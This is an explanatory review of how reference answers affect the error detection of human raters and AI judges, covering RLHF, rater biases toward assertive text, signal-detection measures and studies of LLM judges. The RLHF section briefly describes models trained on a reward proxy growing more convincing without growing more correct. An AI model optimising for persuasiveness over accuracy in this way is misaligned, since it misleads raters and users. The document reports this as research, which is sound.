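# Reference answers shown to human raters of AI outputs

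## What is a reference answer, and what does a rater do with it?

A reference answer is an answer to a question, usually an expert's, that a person called a rater uses to judge whether an AI model answered the same question well. Many researchers call it a gold answer, and exam markers use an answer key in much the same way. Raters score a model's outputs or pick the better of two. The questions can come from medicine, law or mathematics, and raters often don't know the right answer themselves.

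### How a rating becomes training

Developers also use ratings to train models. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to questions instead of just continuing a text. Second, they collect judgments from raters, most often comparisons between two answers, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number predicting how much raters would like it. Third, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

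Raters score only a sample of the answers. In the third step, the reward model scores every new answer in their place, based on whatever best predicts the raters' scores, whether that is accuracy or an assured tone. Lambert describes the resulting signal as at best a proxy for what developers want, and a model trained on it can become more convincing without becoming more correct.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's pretraining on huge amounts of text. When a mathematics problem has a definite answer, a program can check the model's answer against it without a rater. Usually no program can check an explanation of a drug interaction or a contract clause, so errors go unnoticed unless a person spots them.

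Rating scales make this harder. On a five-point scale that Lambert gives as an example, a 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, while a 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. The scale combines correctness and pleasantness in one number, and a rater who cannot judge correctness still has to enter a score.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what influences raters' overall scores. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, which is surprising for a score meant to measure quality, perhaps because anyone can see a refusal while a factual error takes work to find.

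The same researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously. To estimate the true error rate, they checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger when the text was more assertive. Across all the texts, perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish which causes which, since better answers may sound more confident. The crowdworkers also showed a general halo effect, marking an answer as less factual when a model had written it for a different prompt, although its facts had not changed.

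These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact figures should not carry much weight today. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, because a rater notices tone without effort but needs minutes to check a claim. The underlying weakness has also outlasted the older models, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the pattern in its title.

Length is another surface cue that a rater can use. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that pass from raters' judgments into models. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge legal work, cautions that a preference for length is not always a mistake in law, where a better answer may well be longer because it deals with edge cases. But a rater who does not know the law cannot tell useful length from padding.

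### What a reference is, and the two errors

A source, a rubric and a rater's own search can resemble a reference answer, but they do different jobs. A source is the material that an output has to be faithful to, such as the article behind a summary or the sentence behind a translation. A rater with only a source still has to find the answer in it. A rubric is a list of separately scored criteria. One for a legal memo might award a point for naming the governing statute, but unless the rubric also names the statute, the rater has to know it. Some graders split a reference into single facts and check off each one, which falls between using a reference and using a rubric. When raters search for themselves, each decides which pages to trust and when to stop, so two raters may find different evidence. A reference gives them all the same standard, whether or not it is correct.

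A rater can go wrong in two ways, with or without a reference answer. A false approval is a wrong answer that the rater accepts as correct. A false rejection is a correct answer that the rater marks as wrong or scores too low. Most of the worry about untrained raters is about false approvals, because fluent, confident nonsense produces them. But a reference can cause false rejections. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to grade short answers, gives an example from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Contestants had to name a fibre-optic instrument with which a surgeon could look inside you. The expected response was "laparoscope". A contestant answered "endoscope", and the show's professional judges, who had the reference in front of them, ruled it incorrect before reversing the decision.

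To tell whether references help, we need to know both how often raters approve wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones. A rater who rejects every answer that differs from the reference by a word will hardly ever approve a wrong one, but will be useless because they also reject correct answers that are worded differently.

### One rating task, step by step

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually explicit procedure for judging an answer against a reference. It uses SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Researchers usually graded systems on SQuAD by comparing strings, so "Napoleon" got no credit when the reference was "Napoleon's". Bulian and colleagues wanted people to judge whether a system's answer could replace the reference.

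The rater sees the question, the Wikipedia passage, the reference and the candidate, which is the system's answer. The instructions refer to the reference simply as the "first answer" and to the candidate as the "second answer". Then come up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the second answer completely different from the first?
2. If someone asking this question got the second answer instead, would they learn at least as much, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
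3. Does the second answer leave out important information?
4. Does it add information that is misleading or far more than anyone needs?

If the rater answers "yes" to the first question, the candidate fails and the task ends. The task also ends if the rater answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The candidate then passes, and only in this case does it count as equivalent to the reference. A rater who answers "no" to both goes on to the last two questions, which record what went wrong.

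In early rounds, the second question was simply whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, and the details were in the general instructions. Raters were often confused, so the researchers moved the details into the question, which made it longer. They also avoided using the word "equivalence" with raters, who might each have read it differently.

The word is slightly misleading because the relation is asymmetric. A candidate can be better than the reference and still pass. One SQuAD question asks what acquired condition results in immunodeficiency in humans, and the reference is "HIV/AIDS". Raters approved a candidate that also listed the use of immunosuppressive medication. If the two answers were swapped, the shorter one would presumably fail for omitting the medication.

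Another question from the dataset is how much researchers now think sea levels will rise from 1990 to 2100. The passage reports an analysis based on scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the reference is "50–140 cm". The first of the three candidates below is from the dataset, and the other two are invented to illustrate the procedure.

The first candidate, "0.5–1.4 m", is a paraphrase. It is not a completely different answer, so the rater goes on to the second question. Half a metre is 50 centimetres and nothing is missing, so the rater answers "yes" and is finished. The usual automatic measure of word overlap gives this candidate a zero.

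The second candidate, "0.5–1.4 m above 1990 levels, under the IPCC's scenarios", is more specific. The rater again passes it on the first question. The second question takes some judgment this time, because the candidate includes details that the reference lacks. They are relevant and the passage supports them, so the candidate should pass. A rater who thinks they are unnecessary could fail it, which would be a false rejection.

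The third is fluent but wrong: "Researchers now expect a rise of 15 to 40 cm by 2100, driven mainly by the expansion of warming seawater." The range does not overlap with the reference, so a rater can answer "yes" to the first question and stop. A more lenient rater might reason that this is still a rise in centimetres and carry on, but would reach the same verdict by failing it at the second question.

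Without the reference and the passage, the third candidate would probably be the most attractive, because it is a complete sentence, gives a range, and offers a physical cause. A rater who doesn't follow climate science would have no way to tell that the number is wrong, but with the reference they only need to compare two ranges.

The full dataset has 23,260 ratings of 17,655 combinations of question, passage, reference and candidate. The researchers removed candidates that matched a reference exactly, so raters saw only answers that exact match would mark wrong. They judged 55% of these equivalent to the reference. Counting those answers as correct raises the systems' scores noticeably. XLNet, one of the better systems at the time, got 88.6% of its answers right by exact match and 96.7% by human judgment.

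About 2,500 of the combinations had more than one rating. All raters agreed on over 88% of those, and two ratings picked at random for the same example agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.84, above the customary minimum of 0.8. This is good agreement, but the repeat ratings were for answers by XLNet, and all the answers were short phrases taken from a passage. Bulian and colleagues say the method would not carry over directly to long answers.

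Li and colleagues got a somewhat lower alpha, 0.75, on 6,626 examples with two ratings each. Their crowdworkers judged language models' free-form answers against references, using seven rules adapted from quiz competitions. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had no reference, reached 0.64 on another agreement measure when judging whether a text contained a factual error. The tasks and measures differ too much to conclude from these three numbers that references improve agreement.

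Agreement among raters shows that they apply the standard in the same way, but if the reference answer is wrong, they can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

### From "is it true?" to "does it match?"

Bulian and colleagues argue that checking a candidate against a known true answer is much simpler than answering the question. They support this with a small language model trained to predict the raters' verdicts. It agreed with the raters 89.3% of the time when given only the two answers, 90.7% when also given the question, and 89.5% when given both the question and the passage. They also reviewed 100 random examples and estimated that only 2–3% needed a close look at the passage.

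Most of these verdicts depend on comparing two phrases, which a rater can do without expertise. The weakness is that a rater can compare the phrases correctly without knowing whether either is true.

The person who writes a reference answer decides how much detail the question demands, and the rater enforces that decision, often without knowing that it was made. Li and colleagues give the example of the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The answer "Europe" is right if the reference is "Europe", but wrong if the reference is "France", because it is not specific enough.

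The rater's instructions also affect the verdict. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), annotators mark a response correct if it contains at least one of the reference answers. They need not check its other claims unless those are so nonsensical that they spoil the whole response. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one question was what profession two men shared, and the gold answer was "actor". A model answered with actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer, and the human verdict was "incorrect". That answer would apparently pass under the first paper's rule because it includes "actor". I would not call either rule a mistake (a grader of short trivia answers can reasonably ignore extra details), but the lenient one lets false statements through when they accompany a correct one.

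Extra detail in an answer is hard to rate even under a strict rule. Bulian and colleagues point out that a model may add a middle name or a more precise date that the passage does not support. The rater cannot use the reference to confirm or refute the addition, so they must look it up or guess, as they would without a reference.

Ho and colleagues deal with part of this by also giving raters the passage and making it the final authority in ambiguous cases. They also discarded every question whose gold answer was incorrect, which left 161 of the 200 they had sampled. On the other 39, a rater who only matched answers to the reference would have accepted any answer that repeated the mistake and rejected any correct one.

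## How much better do people detect factual errors when they have a reference?

Raters with a reference might catch more errors only because they reject more answers overall, so researchers have to measure the reference's effect on wrong and correct answers separately.

### Hits, false alarms and strictness

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the rater marks as wrong. Each false alarm is a false rejection, and each wrong answer that the rater passes is a false approval. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of correct answers that the rater passes. A rater who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

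Many studies report only accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, which depends on how many of the answers are correct. If nine in ten answers are correct, a rater who approves all of them without reading them is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates how well a rater tells wrong answers from right ones from how readily they call an answer wrong. Suppose every answer leaves the rater with some degree of suspicion. Wrong answers leave more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and the rater rejects whatever passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

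d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Strictness depends on where the rater sets the threshold. Half the sum of the same two z-values measures it, with higher numbers for raters who reject more. (Textbooks usually reverse the sign and call it the criterion.)

The numbers in this table are invented. A rater judges 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, first without a reference and then with one. The reference has one of two effects.

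| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | d′ | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 50 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Reference: stricter only | 84 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Reference: stricter and more discerning | 93 | 31 | 0.81 | 1.97 | 0.49 |

In the second row, the rater catches 34 more errors but also fails 34 more correct answers, and d′ is unchanged. This could happen if the rater doesn't understand the subject and treats any visible difference from the reference as a mistake. Reporting only the hit rate would make the result look like a large improvement.

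In the third row, the rater catches 43 more errors and wrongly rejects only 15 more correct answers. Sensitivity has doubled, so if the rater became less strict and went back to rejecting 16 correct answers, they would still catch about 84 errors, compared with 50 before.

Overall accuracy can fall despite this improvement. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the rater in the third row would be right 71% of the time with the reference, down from 81% without it, because the extra false rejections would outnumber the extra errors caught.

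The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and correct answers, which is only an approximation. It also fails when a rater catches every error or none, because z is then infinite.

### The closest experiments on people

A simple, direct test would be to split raters at random into two halves, show both the same AI answers, and give only one half the reference. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on people rating AI answers. The research on exam marking, and on grading in medicine and law, is large and may contain closer comparisons.

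Researchers usually give every rater the reference. For example, in *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) paid master's students in technical subjects to mark AI solutions to mathematics problems against reference answers, and treated the students' verdicts as more reliable than an AI model's. This is a sensible way to get labels, but it can't show how much the reference helped, because no group worked without it.

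The study closest to a direct test is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Crowdworkers judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. All of them could research online, and some also saw the output of an AI fact-checker, which searched the web, quoted passages from pages it found, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

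The researchers divided the pool into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the fact-checker, and the other nine saw different parts or arrangements of its output. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and gave the right verdict only about 60% of the time.

Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and quoted evidence, without the reasoning or the verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help produced a statistically significant gain overall, but this result (p = 0.023) is only modest evidence because there were nine aided groups. In a larger follow-up, 264 raters with the same help reached 75.1% on these sentences, though they could include people who had practiced in the earlier rounds.

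Showing the verdict and reasoning as well had much larger effects, both good and bad. These raters reached 84–86% when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters on the same sentences, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

None of this help was a reference answer, but a reference is in one respect more like the verdict than the quotations, because it gives an answer. A reference written by an expert should also be right far more than 60% of the time. The 13 to 15 points that raters gained from correct verdicts may therefore be a better guide to the value of a good reference than the four points they gained from evidence.

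The comparison is loose, though. Jain and colleagues warned raters that the AI's verdict could be wrong, whereas a rater who receives a "gold answer" has less reason to doubt it. The AI fact-checker had also already judged the sentence, while a rater with a reference has to make the comparison themselves. And because the results are given only as accuracy, they don't show how much of any change came from raters being stricter.

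### Experts with something to check against

Expertise does not eliminate the problem. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims, the researchers hid 143 whose status they already knew, 120 with planted errors and 23 that were sound. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

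Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Over three more rounds, they saw the verdicts and supporting evidence of successively stronger AI agents and decided whether to change their own verdicts. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The first figure is even worse than it looks, because so many of the claims contained errors that someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The specialists got 87 claims right, at most 23 of which were sound, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors (53–73%). By the end, they had 130 claims right, so they had caught at least 107 errors (89%).

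So the hit rate definitely rose. The false-alarm rate is less certain, since all 13 remaining mistakes could have been sound claims that the specialists rejected, which would be more than half of the sound claims.

Huang and colleagues also track what happened when an expert and an agent disagreed. In the round that brought accuracy to about 80%, the agent was right and the expert wrong on 28% of the hidden claims, and the experts corrected themselves on four-fifths of these. The expert was right and the agent wrong on another 16%, and the experts switched to the wrong answer on about a sixth of those. When both started out wrong, no expert found the right answer.

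The experiment had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the agents' evidence from the effect of reviewing the same claims a second, third and fourth time. An AI's verdict with evidence is also not a reference answer. But the study does show that motivated specialists can miss many errors on their own and find most of them when they have something specific to check against.

### Students who mark their own answers

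Education researchers have compared judgments made with and without a correct answer, although the raters are students judging their own work. The students typically read a text, try to recall definitions from it, and then estimate how well they did. The half who can see the correct definitions while estimating judge themselves more accurately than the half who can't. Kent State University's publication list, *Text Comprehension*, includes experiments that provide correct answers to college students and older adults.

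*Improving calibration over texts by providing standards both with and without idea-units* tested two kinds of standard on 127 university students. After trying to recall a definition, half saw the full correct version. The other half saw it split into the units a correct answer had to contain. The study reports that standards improved calibration, the match between students' estimated and actual performance. Both groups had a standard, so comparing them tests the effect of its format and does not isolate the effect of having one.

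A student who half remembers a definition is in much the same position as a rater who knows little about a subject. An incomplete answer can look fine to either of them until they see the complete one beside it. But students also have a reason to judge their own answers generously, which raters of AI answers don't have.

Students can also become better calibrated without getting better at detecting errors. If they overrate themselves, a standard that made them stricter, so that they lowered every estimate by the same amount, would bring their estimates closer to their marks. It would not make them more sensitive to the difference between their good answers and their bad ones.

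### Agreement among raters with the same reference

Studies of legal answers offer weaker evidence because they measure whether raters agree and have no comparison group without a reference. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers.

One question was whether to include an open-air corridor or stop at the inner wall when measuring a floor to decide if it counts as "windowless", a category with extra fire-safety requirements. The fire-safety decree refers to a decree under the Building Act, which defines floor area by the centrelines of walls and columns. Few people outside the field would know to look there. The official answer identifies the provision, so a rater only has to check whether the model's answer agrees with it.

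Two of the researchers independently rated GPT-4o's answers with the official answers and the relevant legal texts in front of them. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each rater marked about 72% of the answers correct, which is the share in the study's human labels, they agreed on roughly 95% of the answers.

Chae and colleagues conclude that these materials made reliable rating feasible without specialist legal training. That seems plausible for someone comparing two explanations of the same rule. But the raters were researchers who had all reviewed the questions alongside candidate statutes while building the dataset, so they were not ordinary laypeople. No one rated the answers without the materials, so the study can't show how much of the agreement came from the official answers, the legal texts or this earlier work.

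High agreement also doesn't prove that the verdicts were accurate, since the reference answer may be out of date and mislead both raters in the same way. Without it, they might have guessed differently, and the researchers would have seen from the disagreement that something was unclear. Huang and colleagues similarly criticize using agreement to evaluate expert labels, because it can't reveal blind spots that the experts share.

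The legal texts gave the two Korean raters some protection, since they could have noticed a conflict between the official answer and the law.

Raters with a reference can still disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded answers to a mock Thai bar exam and gave one answer scores of 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

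All three had the question, the official grading regulation and the gold answer, and they had written the questions and gold answers themselves. Lack of guidance therefore seems an unlikely explanation.

The question was about when a company is bound by its director's dealings with someone who acted in good faith. The candidate reached the right conclusion but argued only from Section 1023 of the code and didn't cite Section 1023/1, which contains the decisive exception for good faith. All three examiners accepted the conclusion but disagreed about how the omission affected the reasoning.

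Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns at most 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. The regulation has no rule for scoring an answer with a missing citation. The examiners could see from the gold answer what was missing, but they were given no guidance on how many points to deduct.

The examiners all graded the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.36 overall. It was 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions and −0.34, which is worse than chance, on the five answers to this one. Three of those five had the same missing citation, and excluding them raised the overall alpha to 0.73. These figures are rough because there were so few answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Even so, the examiners agreed fairly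 well except where the rules left a gap.

Written instructions can settle some cases that a reference leaves unclear. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told raters to mark "December" as incorrect if the reference was "December 20", but to accept extra information unless it was wrong or conflicted with the rest of the answer. Raters who felt they didn't know enough to decide could choose "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", and the researchers would review the answer. So even for short answers, raters can need more knowledge than the reference supplies.

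### Where the gain should be largest and smallest

Without a direct test, we have to infer the size of the gain from how raters use a reference. The gain should be largest for short answers to questions that have one correct answer and that the rater knows nothing about. Such a rater can barely tell a wrong date from the right one (d′ near zero), but can compare the answer with a reference when given one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found a similar contrast in AI judges, whose balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.919 with a reference on single-answer questions but stayed about the same on summaries.

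Assistance helps less when raters can check the answer themselves. When Jain and colleagues ran another wave of tests after their pool had become more practised, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the evidence that had helped earlier no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A correct reference is unlikely to reduce accuracy in this way, but it also helps less when a rater already knows the answer or can quickly look it up.

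Long answers are also difficult because the reference may cover only some of their claims. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and the reference covers eight. If errors are equally likely in every claim, 60% of them will be in claims the reference doesn't cover. A rater who catches 90% of the covered errors and 30% of the others will catch 54% overall, compared with the 30% they would catch without a reference. Seeing that some claims match the reference may also make the rater trust the rest more.

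Coverage would be an even bigger problem for the research reports that Huang and colleagues studied. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and an expert can need hours to check just one, so a reference of ordinary length would not cover most of the report's claims.

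## Do AI judges given references show the same gain?

The experiment that seems not to have been done with people is easy to run on an AI judge, a language model that does the rater's job. The judge grades an answer without a reference, then grades it again with one, and unlike a person, it has no memory of the first time. Each verdict costs little, so researchers can collect thousands and count false approvals and false rejections separately.

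Studies of AI judges still need a standard for which answers are correct. Some of them used the reference to help set that standard, which can make the gain look larger than it is.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used 160 questions with worked answers written by financial professionals, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Each financial question and its answer took about an hour to write and check. One asks how a two-year telephone lease would affect a set of accounts. Six models produced 1,200 responses, and experts marked each response three times, failing it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the markings gave no clear verdict.

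Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the expert's answer as the reference. The experts had also marked the judges' own answers, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer | Could not answer: no reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
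|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions they couldn't answer, the judges did little better than chance until they had the expert's answer. Their own answers were little help, because on these questions the judge was using a wrong answer as its standard. An expert's reference also improved agreement on questions the judges could answer, but by less. (Kappa depends on how many of the responses are correct, so the left and right halves of the table aren't directly comparable.)

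The experts saw the same references as the judge when they marked the responses. If a reference contained a mistake or an unusual choice, the expert and the judge could both have followed it, and the study would have counted this as agreement. The professionals checked their references carefully, so this probably explains only a small part of such a large gain.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) suggests that the pattern arises because a judge without a reference can compare an answer only with the one it would have given, so it must in effect solve the question to grade it.

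A simplified calculation shows what follows. Suppose a question has k possible answers, and the judge picks the right one with probability c. It passes a candidate only if the candidate matches its own pick, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. It then passes a correct candidate with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1), so

balanced accuracy = ½ [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

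With four options, a judge that guesses (c = 0.25) scores 0.5, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 0.8. For a free-text question with countless possible answers, the last term drops out and the score is (1 + c)/2. A reference replaces the judge's own pick, so c becomes the probability that the reference is right. Mistakes in comparing the two answers lower the score.

The formula gives a perfect score when c is 1, yet GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly. One possible reason is that a judge reads the candidate answer before working out its own. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge's verdict on an answer it has already seen does not track correctness. A judge could then accept a persuasive wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly on its own.

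### Correct references and wrong ones

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether it matters who wrote the reference. They gave all five judges GPT-4o's answers as references, using only answers that experts had verified as correct. Agreement with the experts was 0.61 with these references, 0.69 with human-written ones and 0.46 with none. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap, and Krumdick and colleagues conclude that whether a reference is correct matters more than who wrote it.

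Model-written references that nobody has checked can be unreliable. The researchers reviewed the GPT-4 references that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

They also had people edit the expert references to make the final answer wrong while keeping the style the same. With these, agreement fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference, because the judges rejected many correct responses. With references taken at random from other questions, agreement was 0.50. Judges can apparently ignore a reference about a different subject, but a plausible wrong answer to the same question misleads them.

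A judge that followed the wrong references completely would have failed nearly every response, giving a kappa of about 0. The judges still passed some responses, mostly because of reasoning errors, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed when they didn't. Occasionally a judge correctly identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that disregard references conflicting with what they learned in training.

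### Does a stronger judge still need one?

The judges in *No Free Labels* are now old, and newer models can answer more questions on their own. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, and two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, as judges. The 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, and a program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Some questions require a figure from one paper, others a median or a trend across many. Six systems answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

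Without a reference, Opus accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the correct ones. With the computed answer and a rule for how close a number had to be, it accepted 0.1% and rejected 2.3%. Both kinds of error fell, so the reference did more than make the judge stricter or more lenient. Opus's balanced accuracy therefore rose from 0.79 to 0.99. For the small models, balanced accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.87 with Qwen3-14B and from 0.60 to 0.88 with Qwen3-8B.

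The researchers scored the verdicts against the same reference that Opus was shown, so Opus only had to compare two values under a stated rule. This makes its near-perfect result less impressive. The comparison isn't trivial for small models, though, since Qwen3-14B rejected 16.6% of the correct answers.

Opus did no better when it had up to eight passages from the scientific literature in place of the reference. This is unsurprising for questions about a median over hundreds of papers, which eight passages can't establish. But even when the question concerned a single paper, Opus accepted 30% of the wrong answers with passages and 35% without them. Papers report results for control cells and secondary devices as well as for their best device, and a passage may not make clear which figure the question is about. The result is consistent with the experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which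 people gained only about four points from evidence and much more from a correct verdict.

Many of the questions need figures compiled from a whole database, and Qwen3-14B got only 4.2% of them right without looking anything up. Han and colleagues' results therefore don't show how much Opus would gain on ordinary factual questions, where it would often know the answer.

### One right answer or many

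*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by three researchers at a company called Hosho, directly compares references with sources. The main judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded 500 pairs of answers to questions, each pair containing one correct answer and one plausible false one. It also looked for factual errors in 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained one.

| What the judge saw | Questions: balanced accuracy | Summaries: balanced accuracy | Summaries: errors found | Summaries: correct sentences flagged |
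|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 0.645 | 0.565 | 93% | 80% |
| Source only | 0.852 | 0.769 | 84% | 31% |
| Reference only | 0.919 | 0.552 | about 95% | 85% |
| Source and reference | about 0.90 | 0.618 | 93% | 70% |

On the questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the source, but the researchers caution that this is partly because each question has one correct answer. A correct candidate repeats the reference, so the judge can hardly reject it. The judge wrongly rejected 4.4% of correct answers with the reference, compared with about 15% with the source.

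The researchers think it is fairer to compare the share of false answers the judge caught, because a false answer doesn't repeat the reference. The judge caught 88.2% of false answers with the reference and 85.0% with the source. So about three-quarters of the reference's lead in balanced accuracy comes from passing correct answers, and a quarter from catching false ones.

The judge with neither aid rejected 54% of the correct answers, so its balanced accuracy of 0.645 implies that it caught roughly 83% of the false ones. The reference raised that catch rate by only about five points, and most of the improvement came from fewer false rejections. A developer worried mainly about false approvals would therefore get much less from the reference than the headline figures suggest.

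The question may have been part of the problem. When the researchers removed it and had the judge grade the answer alone, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, contrary to their prediction. They suggest that the question had prompted the judge to recall its own answer and use that as a reference. This fits the idea that judges grade by implicitly solving the problem, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

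On the news summaries, the judge did no better with the reference alone than with nothing. Adding the reference to the article raised the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. The reference was one of many acceptable summaries, and the judge apparently treated a true sentence as unsupported if the reference didn't mention it.

These results call for some caution because most of the researchers' numerical predictions failed. They recorded 83 testable claims in advance and tested 81, of which 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Outsiders can't verify the record because it was in a private repository. The two predictions about references and summaries succeeded, but when the researchers predicted the effect of adding the reference to the article, they already knew that the reference alone had done badly. The question-answering comparison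 was exploratory, and they made no prediction for it. Both results barely changed across three runs, but each comes from one dataset.

### A test against people who never saw the reference

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 438 instructions of 11 kinds for *HREF*, from summarising to writing poems, each with a human-written response. People compared pairs of model responses without seeing the human-written one, so it couldn't influence the standard used to assess the AI judges. The AI judges then made the same 1,752 comparisons with and without it.

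The gains were small. Agreement with people rose from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4, from 64.8% to 66.4% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 66.2% to 67.9% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It fell from 58.7% to 56.8% for the smallest judge, perhaps because that model wasn't capable enough to use the extra text. There was little room for improvement, since the human annotators agreed with each other only 67.0% of the time. They also had no reference, so some of their preferences on factual questions were presumably mistaken. If a reference corrected a judge that had made the same mistakes, the judge would then agree with the annotators less often.

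The effect of a reference varied widely between tasks. For the larger Llama judge, agreement rose by 8.2 points on questions about a supplied text and by 7.0 on reasoning over numerical data, but fell by 2.8 on brainstorming and 5.0 on fact checking. A reference ought to help with fact checking, and it did help both versions of GPT-4. Agreement also rose by 6.2 points on creative and other free writing, where many responses are acceptable. This seems to conflict with the result on news summaries, but the judges were doing different tasks. Those in *HREF* chose the better of two responses with the human-written one as context, while Gemini was looking for errors and could mistake any difference from the reference for an error.

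Human-written responses also worked better as context than responses by GPT-4 Turbo, for every judge. Lyu and colleagues don't report verifying the GPT-4 Turbo responses, so this need not conflict with Krumdick and colleagues' finding about verified answers. The human-written responses were useful as a guide even though the judges strongly preferred model responses when comparing the two directly.

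### Too generous or too harsh?

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested what their judges knew about a task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference. In three languages, judges without a reference tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings. A reversal isn't necessarily a correction, but on a subset that people also judged, the changed verdicts generally matched theirs.

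*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly found that scores from 12 judges rating responses one at a time clustered near the top of the scale. The proposed explanation is that most responses look strong in isolation.

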